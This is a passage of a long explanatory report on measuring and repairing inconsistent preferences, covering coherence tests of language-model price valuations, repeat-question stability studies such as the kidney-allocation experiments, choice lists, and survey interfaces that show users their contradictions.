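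Suppose a model's answers imply that the user would pay up to $400 for flight A, listed at $300, and up to $520 for flight B, listed at $380. A is worth $100 more than it costs and B is worth $140 more, so B's price could rise by $40 before the two offers were equally good. A direct comparison of the flights should therefore also give $40. If it gives $90, the results of the two formats differ by $50, or about 15% of the average listed price.

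The second test uses only one format. It compares the direct answer for A and B with the sum of the answers for A to a third flight, C, and for C to B. If those answers are $70 and −$30, the direct answer should again be $40. The same requirement applies to chains of ratios, except that ratios are multiplied instead of added.

Ford and colleagues applied both tests to flights, apartments and hotels, with three descriptions of a user's wishes for each. One of them read, in part, "Keeping the fare low is my main priority." They put 300 questions to each of six models, 15 times per question, and compared the average answers. Each question was a separate request, so a model couldn't refer to its earlier answers. The table shows how often the two sides of each test differed by more than chance would explain:

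| Model | Direct answer differed from the chain (96 tests) | Direct answer differed from the two stated prices (48 tests) | Direct answer and stated prices favoured opposite offers (48 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69% | 85% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53% | 77% | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 39% | 83% | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 40% | 65% | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55% | 88% | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6% | 42% | 1 |

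For every model, answers disagreed more often between formats than within one. The disagreements between formats rarely changed which offer ranked first, but in up to 6 of the 48 cases a program would have recommended a different offer depending on the format used. Repeating the questions more times wouldn't help, because the disagreements are between averages.

Ford and colleagues also looked for the set of item values that best fitted all of a model's answers. Five models failed this broader test for all nine combinations of product and user description, and Qwen failed it for four. The typical remaining error was 2–6% of the listed price for flights and apartments, but 19–45% for hotels. The hotel figures need some caution because the study had only three types of room, which gave the fit much less freedom. The study also combined each type with prices of $100, $550 and $1,000, so some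 questions involved unlikely offers, such as a half-star room for $1,000 a night.

Qwen had low failure rates, but its remaining error was the largest of the six models for both flights and hotels, so it isn't necessarily the most consistent. Its answers probably varied more from one request to the next, which makes a real disagreement harder to distinguish from chance. Designers comparing models should consider both the size of the errors and the number of failed tests.

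When Ford and colleagues divided one change, such as a difference in floor area, into a chain of smaller steps, all six models had larger average errors with 8 or 16 steps than with two. For GPT-OSS, the error rose from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with 16. Rounding could cause this. If a change is worth $80 in total, each of 16 steps should be worth $5, but a model that answers $10 every time will double the total. The study used only four such chains, so it can't establish how quickly errors grow in general.

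The test assumes that price can simply be subtracted from value, which ignores budgets, so people with coherent preferences can fail it. For example, someone who can spend at most $500 may name $500 as the most they would pay for either of two luxury rooms, yet accept a higher price for the better one when both are listed at $300. Ford and colleagues also used only one wording for each kind of question, so other wordings might produce smaller or larger disagreements.

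Ford and colleagues recommend running the tests on a program's own items before relying on a model's numbers, and checking the model's judgements against people's where possible. They have not yet run the same tests on people. The experiments with bets suggest that people would also fail, but don't show whether they would fail by more or less than the models. Ford and colleagues propose putting both kinds of question to the people who wrote the descriptions. This would show how much of the inconsistency the model adds, and which kind of question brings its answers closer to the person's own.

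## Repeating questions to measure how stable the answers are

Repeating questions can reveal mistakes that leave no contradiction after a merge sort, such as two neighbouring items in the wrong order. It also shows how far to trust answers to questions asked only once. But people change their answers for several reasons, which can't be distinguished if the repeats are badly planned.

### What the disagreement rate means

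Suppose a person answers a two-option question twice, giving their usual answer with probability *p* each time, whatever they answered before. Their answers differ if they give the usual answer first and the other one second, or the other way round. Each order has probability *p*(1 − *p*), so the chance of a disagreement is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 24% if *p* is 0.86 and 50% if the person answers at random.

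A person who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will contradict themselves on almost a quarter of the questions they see twice. Studies that ask a question many times usually report how often a person gives their most common answer. Studies that ask only twice can report only how often the two answers differ, so designers should convert one figure into the other before comparing results.

The formula describes one person and one question, and it can mislead when applied to an average. If half of a group always give the same answer and the other half have a *p* of 0.72, the average *p* is 0.86, and the formula gives a disagreement rate of 24%. The group's actual rate is 20%, because the first half never disagree with themselves and the second half do so 40% of the time.

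When stability is measured by how often a person gives their most common answer, asking only a few times makes people look more stable than they are. Someone who answers by flipping a coin will give the same answer all three times in a quarter of cases and split two to one in the rest, so their most common answer accounts for 75% of their answers on average. With ten flips, the average falls to 62%. The disagreement rate between pairs of answers doesn't have this problem, because it averages 50% for this person however many times they are asked.

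### Planning the repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of the questions given to each person who rates language model outputs, with at least 20 other questions between a question and its repeat. They also recommend at least 15–20 repeats per person. They estimate that if five people each rate 2,000 items at $0.50 per rating, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. A short survey can't meet both the percentage and the minimum. If a merge sort takes 45 questions, 5–8% is only two to four repeats, while 15 repeats would make the survey a third longer.

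Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate of one person's disagreement rate. If the true rate is 24%, the observed rate will usually fall between 5% and 43%. For 100 such people with 20 repeats each, the average observed rate will usually fall between 22% and 26%. A designer who only needs to know how stable a group's answers are can therefore use very few repeats per person, but one who wants to judge individuals needs many more.

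The measured stability depends largely on which pairs are repeated. A random sample of pairs estimates the stability of the whole set of answers. Easy pairs, on which nearly everyone agrees, show whether people are paying attention, and close pairs show where a person's preferences are uncertain. After a merge sort, neighbours in the final ranking are the natural choice for close pairs. With 15 items there are 14 such pairs, and the program has already asked about each one once. Their disagreement rate will probably be higher than the rate for all pairs, so it shouldn't be used to estimate the overall rate.

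People may remember their first answer if a question is repeated a minute later, and their preferences may have changed if it is repeated a month later. It seems best to repeat some questions within a session and some across sessions, because comparing how often answers change in each case shows how much inconsistency the passing of time adds.

The program should also change the layout between repeats. Someone who always clicks the option on the left will look stable if the layout stays the same, but will contradict themselves every time the options swap sides. Swapping the sides in a random half of the repeats lets the designer measure how much position affects answers by comparing the two halves. The order of the attributes should vary too, partly so that people don't recognise the question.

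### Ten sessions of choosing who gets a kidney

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, used many of these precautions. They showed people pairs of imaginary patients and asked which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. Participants could take part in ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs in each. Six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers randomized which side each patient appeared on and varied the order of the attributes. Two further pairs tested attention by including a patient who would lose years of life from the transplant.

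The researchers recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second. They analysed only those who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second. They meant three of the six repeated pairs to be uncontroversial. In one of these, the first patient would gain 20 years and the second 10. The first was also less obese, and only the first had an elderly dependent and would be able to work afterwards. Participants chose the first patient 99.7% of the time. In a controversial pair, one patient had waited longer and had a dependent, but the other would gain twice as many years and could work more hours. The answers to that pair split 53% to 47%.

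In the second study, participants departed from their usual answer on uncontroversial pairs at most 1% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues report an average rate for controversial pairs of about 10–18% across the two studies, though the individual pairs they list range from 10% to 14%. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. The even split on one controversial pair still came mostly from differences between people, since individuals gave their usual answer to it 86% of the time.

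Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. For the three controversial pairs in the second study, people took 11–14 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9–10 seconds when they gave it. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the changes either, because the patients in one of the uncontroversial pairs differed on all five attributes and people's answers were still 99% stable.

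The difficulty of a question better explains why answers are unstable. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's answers to estimate how much weight they gave to each attribute, then scored the patients with those weights. Answers tended to be less stable when the two patients in a pair had closer scores. On the controversial pairs, the rank correlation between the score gap and stability was 0.54. Some of this correlation may come from the method itself, because the estimates also drew on the repeated pairs, and someone who wavers on a pair will tend to get weights that give its two patients similar scores.

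Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem in a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, by estimating the weights only from pairs they didn't repeat. They analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions, with patients who differed on up to eight attributes. People again changed their answers more often when the patients' scores were close, and average instability ranged from 6% to 20% depending on the pair. People who relied on more attributes were also less stable. These rates may be too low for the general public, because most of the 1,227 people who passed all the attention checks dropped out before a third session, and those who stayed may have been more careful.

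Neither study included doctors or patients facing a real decision, and both covered a single moral question. Their figures shouldn't be applied to choices between cameras or apartments. The gap between easy and difficult pairs seems more likely to apply elsewhere, because it appeared in both studies and has a simple explanation.

### Why an answer changes

A changed answer has at least five possible causes, and each predicts a different pattern.

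| Cause | Expected pattern | Useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Rare, and about as common on easy pairs as on close ones | Repeat some easy pairs |
| Near-indifference | Changes on close pairs | Improve one option slightly and see whether the person now picks it reliably |
| Deliberate mixing | Changes even when the person knows the question is a repeat | Announce the repeats, and offer a coin flip for a small fee |
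| Change of mind | One answer early on and the other later, with little switching back | Compare short gaps with long ones |
| No view | Close to an even split, even after a large improvement to one option | Offer a "no opinion" button |

In the kidney studies, slips would account for only a small part of the 12–14% rate on the controversial pairs. People should press the wrong button about equally often on easy and difficult pairs, and the rate on the uncontroversial pairs was 1% or less. In the second study, Boerstler and colleagues also asked people to confirm each choice, and they reversed fewer than 2%. This is weaker evidence, because people soon learn to click through a confirmation box. Neither figure rules out misreading, because someone who misreads one attribute will still choose correctly when everything else favours the same patient, but may choose wrongly when the patients are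 closely matched.

People may also vary their answers on purpose. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) had 80 students choose between pairs of lotteries. In the first part, the repeats of each question were far apart and the students didn't know about them. In a later part, the students were told in advance that each question would appear three times in a row. Students were paid for only one randomly chosen round, so they couldn't spread their risk across rounds.

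When the repeats were far apart, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question. When the repeats came in a row, 71% still did. Nearly all the changes were on four questions where neither lottery was clearly better, such as this one:

- three chances in four of 38 tokens, otherwise 77
- an even chance of 16 or 94 tokens

When Agranov and Ortoleva repeated questions in a row, between 33% and 48% of students changed their answer on each of the four hard questions. Forgetting can't explain these changes, and a change of mind is unlikely within a few seconds. In a questionnaire afterwards, 79% of those who had varied their answers described doing it deliberately, often to hedge or diversify. Agranov and Ortoleva also ran three follow-up experiments, each with a single question asked three times. Half of the participants changed their answers in the experiment with stakes ten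 times higher, 34% in the one about choosing between payments at different dates, and 42% in the one about dividing money among people.

This evidence is open to doubt because telling people they will see a question three times may suggest that the experimenter wants varied answers. The coin flip is a cleaner test. In one repeat of each question, students could pay one token, worth five cents, to have the computer flip a coin to choose for them. A student who was indifferent between the lotteries had no reason to pay, since they could pick either one for free. Only 29% of students ever chose the coin, which suggests that a real wish to randomise is common but may be less common than the 71% implies. However, students who wanted to mix their answers could also do so themselves without paying.

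In *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals* (Shi, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), participants could pay a small fee to choose between a bet and another option themselves, or let a computer choose at random for free. Most people used the free random choice at least some of the time. This shows that people often know they have no firm preference, but it doesn't distinguish people who are nearly indifferent from people who want to randomise, because an indifferent person would also let the computer choose to save the fee.

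A change of mind should show up in the order of the answers. Suppose someone picks A in eight of ten sessions and B in the other two. If the changes are random, the two B answers are equally likely to fall in any of the 45 possible pairs of sessions, so the chance that they are the last two is 1 in 45. If they are the last two, a change of mind becomes a plausible explanation, though one person's answers can't prove it.

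The kidney studies looked for changes of mind by fitting a separate statistical model to each session's answers and comparing the models' predictions. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, compared with 73% for models of different people. Models fitted to answers that a fixed rule gave to the same questions agreed 89% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues conclude that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But the fixed rule made no random mistakes, and models of a person who wavers on close pairs would also agree less than 89% of the time, even if that person's weights never changed.

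Keswani and colleagues found that models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less, with a correlation of −0.12. They also found that some people relied on fewer attributes in later sessions. These people may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have been tired. For the people with the least stable answers, they report a large shift in the weights over time, but their measure adds up the changes between successive sessions. This total can't go down, so random variation alone would make it grow. The two studies show that answers vary, but they are much weaker evidence that preferences changed over two weeks.

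To identify people with no view at all, Ghafouri and colleagues looked at people who had rated the same chatbot response more than once and given scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and 54. Of 44 such cases, Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 to having no real preference and 14 to preferences that people constructed as they answered. They decided mainly by asking whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about. That seems reasonable for a greeting, but it's a judgement about the question, and they acknowledge that the two causes can produce identical answers.

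### When unstable answers look circular

Repeated questions also complicate the search for cycles. Amos Tversky's 1969 study "Intransitivity of Preferences" used five gambles in which the prize rose slightly as the chance of winning fell. People could ignore the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but the large difference between the first and the last was hard to ignore. As Agranov and Ortoleva describe, each person saw each of the ten possible pairs 20 times, with other questions in between, and many gave different answers to the same question. Tversky looked at which gamble each person chose most often from each pair, and found that for some people these choices formed cycles.

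Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober challenged this conclusion in "Transitivity of Preferences" (2011). They argued that a person whose ranking changes from time to time can produce a cycle of majority choices without ever having circular preferences. Suppose someone is equally likely to hold each of these rankings when a question comes up:

- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

Two of the three rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. The person will therefore make each of those choices two-thirds of the time. This pattern looks like a cycle, although every ranking they hold is transitive.

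A stricter test checks whether a person's choices could all come from rankings, even if the ranking changes between answers. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the probabilities of making these choices can add up to at most 2 for someone who always answers from some ranking. If the person makes each choice 60% of the time, the total is 1.8, which changing rankings could explain, but at 80% the total is 2.4, which they couldn't. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober used tests of this kind to re-examine Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the results were consistent with transitive preferences.

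Their argument undermines the older evidence for cycles but doesn't prove that people's preferences are transitive. Someone who really prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but makes many random mistakes, might make each of these choices only 60% of the time and pass the stricter test. One cycle among answers given at different times is poor evidence of a circular preference, so the program should ask about all three pairs several more times before treating the preference as circular.

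### Fitted rankings as a substitute for repeats

Many surveys measure consistency without repeating questions, by counting how often a person's answers conflict with the ranking that best fits those answers. *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (Van Buskirk, Hohmann and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 3,510 academics in the United States. Each person chose the journals and conferences they would like to publish in, then compared them in pairs, making 46 comparisons on average. Of all the answers, 3.3% conflicted with the person's own fitted ranking, and 56% of people had no conflicts.

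This is much lower than the 12–14% for difficult kidney decisions, and academics probably know their journals better than most people know transplant policy. But the two figures measure different things, because the fitting method chose each ranking to agree with the same answers it was then tested against. If someone would prefer one journal on Monday and its close neighbour on Tuesday, the survey would record only one of those answers, and the ranking could usually fit it. The survey also had a button for indifference, which people could use on the closest pairs, and another for undoing a mistake.

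The conflicts still help show where preferences are weak. They tended to involve journals lower in the person's ranking, even compared with simulated people who answered at random under the same scheme for choosing pairs. A program that only needs a person's top few options can therefore repeat questions about those options and accept more uncertainty about the rest.

### Whether to remove inconsistent people

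Ghafouri and colleagues show that removing the people whose answers are least stable can change the results a great deal. They used a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. Removing the less consistent half of the raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency wasn't just random noise that would cancel out.

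The case for filtering is that answers from people with no view add no information and may bias the result. A system trained on biased harm ratings could accept requests that careful raters would reject. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that raters' age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted their inconsistency, so a company can't avoid the problem by recruiting from different groups.

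However, they measured inconsistency without repeating questions. They grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random groups of the same size. A careful rater who gives a mild privacy request 10 and a serious one 90 may therefore count as inconsistent, while someone who gives every privacy request 80 will look very consistent. The measure may score people who judge by topic as more consistent than people who look at the details.

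The flipped verdicts are also hard to attribute to better data. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters, and 17 verdicts changed when they drew the panels only from the more consistent half of raters, compared with 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Neither comparison shows which verdicts were right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a trained model.

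Their own results suggest that inconsistency depends more on the question than on the person answering it. In their statistical model, inconsistency varied over four times as much between themes as between raters. In a separate comparison of requests with the same meaning but different wording, raters' scores differed by more than 30 points in 24% of cases for a technical request about a nuclear reactor, but in 5% for a simple question about Goldman Sachs executives. The reactor request may have been hard for people without the relevant expertise, and removing those people would not make it easier for the remaining raters.

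Filtering by stability also favours people who use simple rules. Someone who always gives the kidney to the patient with more children will answer the same way every time, unless the patients have the same number. A person who weighs eight attributes will often find two patients close, and may then change their answer. Keswani and colleagues found that people who used more attributes were less stable, which suggests that a strict filter would remove many of the people who considered the most information. It would also discard answers to close pairs, which, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, reveal the most about how a person makes trade-offs.

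A filter based on easy questions avoids most of this harm. Suppose a designer repeats 15 easy pairs once each and removes anyone who changes three or more answers. A person who slips on 1% of answers has about a 0.3% chance of being removed, while someone who clicks at random has a more than 99% chance. If the designer applied the same rule to 15 difficult pairs, it would remove about 74% of people who give their usual answer 86% of the time. Those people may be attentive and have real preferences, and they would be removed mostly because the questions were difficult.

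Someone who answers easy pairs consistently but changes their answers on difficult ones should stay in the data. The designer can ask them the difficult questions again, offer an "unsure" button, or use a model that gives unstable answers less weight. If nearly everyone wavers on a question, it is better to check the wording before considering whether to remove participants. When a designer removes people, it seems wise to publish the results both with and without them, as the cystic fibrosis study did, so that readers can see how much the removal changes the results.

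## Showing people their contradictions and letting them repair them

A designer who filters data after a survey can no longer ask people what they meant. An interface that detects a contradiction during the session can block the conflicting answer, warn the user at once, show the answers for review at the end, or record the conflict without mentioning it.

| Response | What the user sees | What it costs | How it fails |
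|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Only answers that fit the earlier ones | Almost no time | Mistakes become invisible, and the program may record something the user didn't mean |
| Warn at once | A message as soon as two answers clash | An interruption for each clash | Users change an answer just to continue, or refuse to change anything |
| Review at the end | A summary of their own answers | A few minutes | Many users leave their contradictions in place |
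| Record silently | Nothing | No time for the user, more analysis for the designer | Nobody corrects slips, and a misunderstanding can spoil every later answer |

### Choice lists that allow only one switch

Blocking is common in choice lists, which economists call multiple price lists. Each row offers a choice between the same gamble and a different sum of money. Suppose the gamble is an even chance of €100 or nothing, and the sums rise from €10 to €90 in steps of €10. Someone who values the gamble at €45 should take it in the first four rows and the money in the other five. But some people switch back and forth. If they take €30 over the gamble and then the gamble over €40, their choices imply that they prefer €30 to €40.

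*Multiple Price Lists for Willingness to Pay Elicitation* (Jack, McDermott and Sautmann, 2022) cites a survey of 54 studies of attitudes to risk, in which 17.1% of observations included multiple switching or choosing a plainly worse option. The rate depends heavily on who is answering. It was only 2.4% in a postal survey of US energy customers. In another study, people with low maths scores were about four times as likely as others to make inconsistent choices.

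Software can prevent multiple switching by asking only for the row where the person would switch. *I Choose For You* (Agranov, Echenique and Saito, 2026), an experiment on decisions made for other people, uses this method. One click fills in the rows above and below, and participants can revise the list before submitting it. This saves effort and produces a usable value for every participant. Someone who clicked the wrong row may also notice the mistake when the rest of the list fills in.

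However, as Jack and colleagues point out, such designs "may not change the incidence of error, only its visibility". If someone clicks at random through a list of nine independent rows, their answers will look inconsistent 98% of the time, because only ten of the 512 possible sets of answers are orderly. If the software allows only one switch, their answers will never look inconsistent, and random switching points will look like real differences in how people feel about risk.

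A designer may also learn something useful from multiple switching. Chew, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple-switching behavior in choice-list elicitation of risk preference*, distinguished regular from irregular patterns of switching. People with more irregular patterns were more likely to violate stochastic dominance, which means choosing a gamble when another offers at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amounts. A designer can learn less from the absence of multiple switching. Yu, Zhang and Zuo (2021), in *Multiple Switching and Data Quality in the Multiple Price List*, found that people who don't switch repeatedly can still make poor decisions.

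Some surveys end the list at the first switch, which is worse than asking for a single switching point because it biases the results in one direction. Suppose the person who values the gamble at €45 has a 5% chance of a slip in each row. A slip in any of the first four rows ends the list too early, so the recorded value has a 19% chance of being too low. It has only a 4% chance of being too high, because only a slip at €50 can cause that. People who realise that switching ends the questions also have a reason to switch early.

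Another design narrows the range in steps, raising the sum if the person prefers the gamble and lowering it if they prefer the money. Suppose someone values the gamble at €25 but mistakenly chooses it over €50 on the first question. The program then asks only about larger sums. Even if every later answer is correct, the program will record a value between €50 and €60. As with an error during a merge sort, the answers contain no contradiction that could reveal the mistake.

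The same problem could affect AI agents that act for a user. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) proposes using choice lists to measure how much risk a user will accept, such as the risk of missing a flight in return for a shorter journey. Because the lists can be demanding enough to cause errors or make users give up, it also mentions a slider for choosing the switching point. A slider is probably easier, but it would hide a user's misunderstanding from the agent. It seems safer to let people answer at least one list freely, then offer them a single switching point to repair any inconsistent answers.

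### Warning people immediately

A warning appears after a user has given contradictory answers and prompts them to review those answers. In *Toward Improved Methods for Measurement of Utility*, Lenert, Sturley and Rupnow (2003) tested an automated procedure for this with 563 internet users who were valuing health states. The program checked whether anyone had scored a more impaired state as better than a less impaired one. These errors affected 17% of ratings. People who made only one or two errors had a 75% chance of repairing them.

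After people repaired their answers, their values resembled those of people who had made no apparent errors. People who refused to repair their answers scored the best state in the series lower than others did, and the worst state higher.

Keeping or dropping the people who refuse therefore changes the average. Suppose most people give the mildest state 0.90 and the most severe 0.30, a gap of 0.60, while those who refuse give 0.75 and 0.45, a gap of 0.30. If a fifth of the sample refuses, including them reduces the average gap to 0.54. A treatment that moves patients from the most severe state to the mildest would then appear 10% less valuable.

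Lenert and colleagues conclude that including these people may bias the average. This is plausible, because careless answers tend to pull ratings at both ends of the scale towards the middle. But someone who sincerely sees little difference between the states would also rate them close together, and is more likely to put two of them in the wrong order. Dropping that person would make the average gap between the states too large. A program could better distinguish the two cases if it asked people why they were refusing.

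Warnings suit cases where someone ranks one state above another that has fewer problems, because the descriptions make the correct order clear. The program can point to the two states and explain the mistake. When someone's choices between rent and travel time conflict, no description can show which answer is wrong, so the program can only point out the conflict.

Ratio judgements raise another difficulty, because nearly everyone's ratios conflict to some extent. If people's errors are typically a factor of about 2.4, like those of most of Sempere's participants, a direct ratio will differ from the product of two others by more than a factor of 2 about 65% of the time. A program that warned about every such difference would interrupt people constantly. Warning only about differences of more than a factor of 10 would interrupt them about 13% of the time and still catch the most serious clashes,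 including typing errors such as an extra zero or two.

Frequent warnings may also lead people to calculate each new ratio from the earlier ones, which Moss advises against. So it seems best to warn people immediately only about likely slips, and to leave conflicts between real trade-offs until the end.

### Reviewing the answers at the end

The best evidence on end reviews comes from studies of the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire that describes health on five dimensions, such as mobility and pain, with five levels each. To estimate values for its 3,125 possible states, researchers ask members of the public to value ten each with the time trade-off. The EuroQol Group, which develops the questionnaire, added a feedback module to the end of this task. It lists the ten states in the order the person's answers imply. The person can flag any that seem out of place, and researchers exclude those answers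 from the analysis.

Wong, Shah and colleagues tested the feedback module with 404 people in the Netherlands and 403 in Hong Kong (*Evaluation of Split Version and Feedback Module*). The share of people with inconsistent answers fell from 17.8% to 10.6% in the Netherlands, and from 31.8% to 22.3% in Hong Kong.

These figures make the module look more like a repair tool than it is. Flagging an answer removes it but does not correct it. Suppose someone values a state with severe pain at 0.7 and an otherwise identical state with moderate pain at 0.5. If they flag the 0.7, the contradiction disappears, but the program no longer has a value from them for severe pain. The contradiction would also disappear if the 0.7 were right and they flagged the 0.5 by mistake. Removing answers cannot create a contradiction, so the module could only lower the count or leave it unchanged.

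People do seem to flag answers for good reason, though. Ludwig, Graf von der Schulenburg and Greiner (2017), in *Valuation of the EQ-5D-5L with composite time trade-off*, gave the module to 100 people, 40 of whom removed a total of 67 of the 1,000 answers. The share of inconsistent answers halved, from 1.4% to 0.7%, and the number of people with an inconsistency fell from 13 to 6. Removing the same number of answers at random would have eliminated about 13% of the contradictory pairs.

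The review took an average of 3.4 minutes in interviews that lasted over an hour, and most people who returned a questionnaire afterwards liked it. One explained that they couldn't remember all their earlier answers during the task. But interviewers reported that some people needed strong encouragement to look at the list again, and a web survey has no interviewer to provide it.

Ludwig and colleagues also had the same 100 people use physical cards to rank the states before valuing them. This took about ten minutes, and many found it too difficult so early in the interview. Interviewers thought the ranking didn't help with the later questions, and the researchers decided to leave it out of the main German study. It seems much easier for people to check a ranking the program has built from their answers than to produce one from scratch.

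A larger study shows how many contradictions a voluntary review leaves behind. Wong, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the Use of a Feedback Module*, used the module with 1,014 people in Hong Kong, and 340 of them removed at least one answer. The study reports that 84% of people who removed answers and had an inconsistency got rid of it. But its detailed counts show that this figure includes 193 people who had no inconsistency in the first place. The counts give a less favourable picture:

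- 287 people had at least one inconsistency before the review.
- 140 of them removed nothing.
- 147 removed at least one answer, and 92 of these ended up with no inconsistencies.

Fewer than a third of the people with contradictions resolved all of them. Most of the people who removed answers had no contradictions. They may have noticed a value that was ranked correctly but much too high, or changed their minds about two states when neither was clearly worse. Those are good reasons to revise an answer, but the module only let them delete it.

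The people who used the module were also younger than those who didn't, and more of them had a post-secondary or degree education (24% compared with 17%). Fewer had personally experienced serious illness (19% compared with 29%). A voluntary review therefore leaves more answers uncorrected among older people, people with less education, and people with first-hand experience of serious illness.

The removals had little effect on the final values. The estimated value of the worst possible state fell from −0.80 to −0.86, and Wong and colleagues found that predictions for the other states were similar. The statistical model fitted slightly better after the removals, but this is weak evidence of better data, because removing answers that conflict with others usually improves the fit.

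An obvious improvement would be to let people value the flagged states again. In the German study, people who used the module removed 1.7 answers on average, and each valuation took just under two minutes. Repeating them would therefore add about three minutes for those who flagged something. The program should hide the ranked list while they answer, because otherwise they could pick a number between the two neighbours. Even then, the new answer might not be closer to the person's real preference.

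### Recording contradictions silently

Recording contradictions silently keeps the interface from pressuring people to appear consistent. It also preserves evidence of badly worded questions, which a designer might never notice if the interface blocked or repaired conflicting answers without keeping the originals.

Jack and colleagues prefer to let people switch freely in choice lists and to estimate the errors afterwards. They randomise whether the sums rise or fall and which option appears first in each row. As with repeated questions, varying the sides exposes people who always click on the left. Their answers then show multiple switching, which the analysis can treat as error, instead of looking like an extremely strong preference.

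But their method estimates averages for a group, and they caution against using such error-prone answers to calculate a value for each individual. Group averages are enough for a researcher who wants to know what a city's residents would pay for a service. An apartment finder has to make a recommendation to one person, so it can't average out that person's mistakes across a group.

The main risk of recording contradictions silently is that a misunderstanding continues unnoticed. Someone who reads a scale from 0 to 100 backwards will reverse every answer. A warning after the second question could correct this in a few seconds, but analysts can only guess later at what happened. Silent recording therefore works best alongside the other ways of handling contradictions. A program can save every original answer, including those it later asks the user to reconsider.

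### Better instructions and practice

Many contradictions come from people who haven't understood the task, and it is better to help them before they answer. In *Multiple Switching Behavior in Multiple Price Lists*, Bruner (2007) had students make ten choices between a gamble and a certain $5. Before some sessions, an experimenter read out a short script explaining that only one choice would determine their earnings, so "a single mistake can be quite costly". Multiple switching fell from 13.3% to 2.3% when the chance of winning varied between rows, and from 25.8% to 6.7% when the prize varied.

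These reductions are large but involve few people. The 13.3% is four students and the 2.3% is one. The two sets of sessions also differed in another task that came between the lists. Bruner argues that the result counts against the theory that people switch repeatedly because they are indifferent, since instructions shouldn't affect indifferent people. That doesn't quite follow, because an indifferent student who hears about costly mistakes may decide to give more consistent answers.

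Other methods take more time. Yu and colleagues used a nudge that reduced multiple switching and improved the quality of people's decisions. Jack and colleagues describe it as prompting people to review their answers and change them if they wished. In a study of casual work contracts, Guiteras and Jack repeated each choice four times and explained the expected take-home pay after each one, which practically eliminated multiple switching. This takes a lot of interview time, and people may begin to give the answer they think the interviewer wants.

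When a survey uses interviewers, their skill matters too. In *Logical inconsistencies in time trade-off valuation of EQ-5D-5L health states*, Yang, van Busschbach and colleagues (2017) analysed 1,296 interviews by 20 interviewers in five Chinese cities. Forty-four percent of respondents gave at least one inconsistent answer. Contradictions became less common as interviewers gained experience, and slight ones were less common when interviewers spent longer on the practice example about living in a wheelchair.

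One interviewer's respondents were about seven times as likely to be severely inconsistent as a typical interviewer's. The estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 2 to 28, because only 74 people in the whole study were severely inconsistent. But it fits the South African survey, where one interviewer also stood out.

Yang and colleagues didn't assign people to longer or shorter explanations at random, so the link with practice time may have other causes. Interested respondents, for instance, may ask more questions about the example and then answer more carefully. People who spent longer on the real questions were more likely to be slightly inconsistent, probably because they were struggling. A program that treats slow answers as careful ones could therefore rate less consistent respondents as more careful.

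The EuroQol Group responded to early problems by adding three practice questions, a prompt after each valuation and regular checks on interviewers. In the German study, which used all of these changes, 6% of people failed to give the worst state the lowest value, compared with at least 20% in the first studies. The changes probably helped, but 83% of the German sample had qualified for university, so the participants may have found the task easier than most people would.

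An interface without an interviewer should start with a practice question that has a clear answer. A user who says they would pay more for an apartment with a broken lift than for the same apartment with a working one has probably misread the question. The program can then explain the task again before the real questions begin.

### When users follow the program

*An empirical comparison of utility assessment programs* (1994) tested four programs that built utility functions from people's answers. Users seemed more willing to accept the functions when a program confronted them with their inconsistencies and made them rework their answers. They also seemed more willing when a program let them manipulate the display directly.

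However, the experiment also confirmed that users will, to some degree, follow a program's recommendation against their own intuitive judgement. Greater acceptance could therefore mean that seeing their contradictions helped people work out what they wanted, or that it persuaded them to trust the program. Comparing the four programs can't show which, because they differed in more than one way.

A program that highlights one of two conflicting answers as the likely mistake makes this problem worse. Many users will change that answer because they assume the program is right. The program should instead show both answers the same way and vary which comes first, so that the layout doesn't influence which one users change.

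### One contradiction, screen by screen

Suppose a user of an apartment finder says they would pay at most €950 a month for the Elm Street apartment, which has a balcony, and at most €850 for the Mill Road apartment, which is near their work. Later, the program shows both at €800, and they choose Mill Road. By their stated prices, Elm Street is worth €150 more than its rent and Mill Road only €50 more, so they should have chosen Elm Street.

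The following sequence is a proposal based on the evidence above, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **The choice.** The user picks Mill Road, and the program saves the answer and moves on. It doesn't warn them, because a sincere person could give both answers. If the two prices had been only €20 apart, it would ignore the conflict as rounding.
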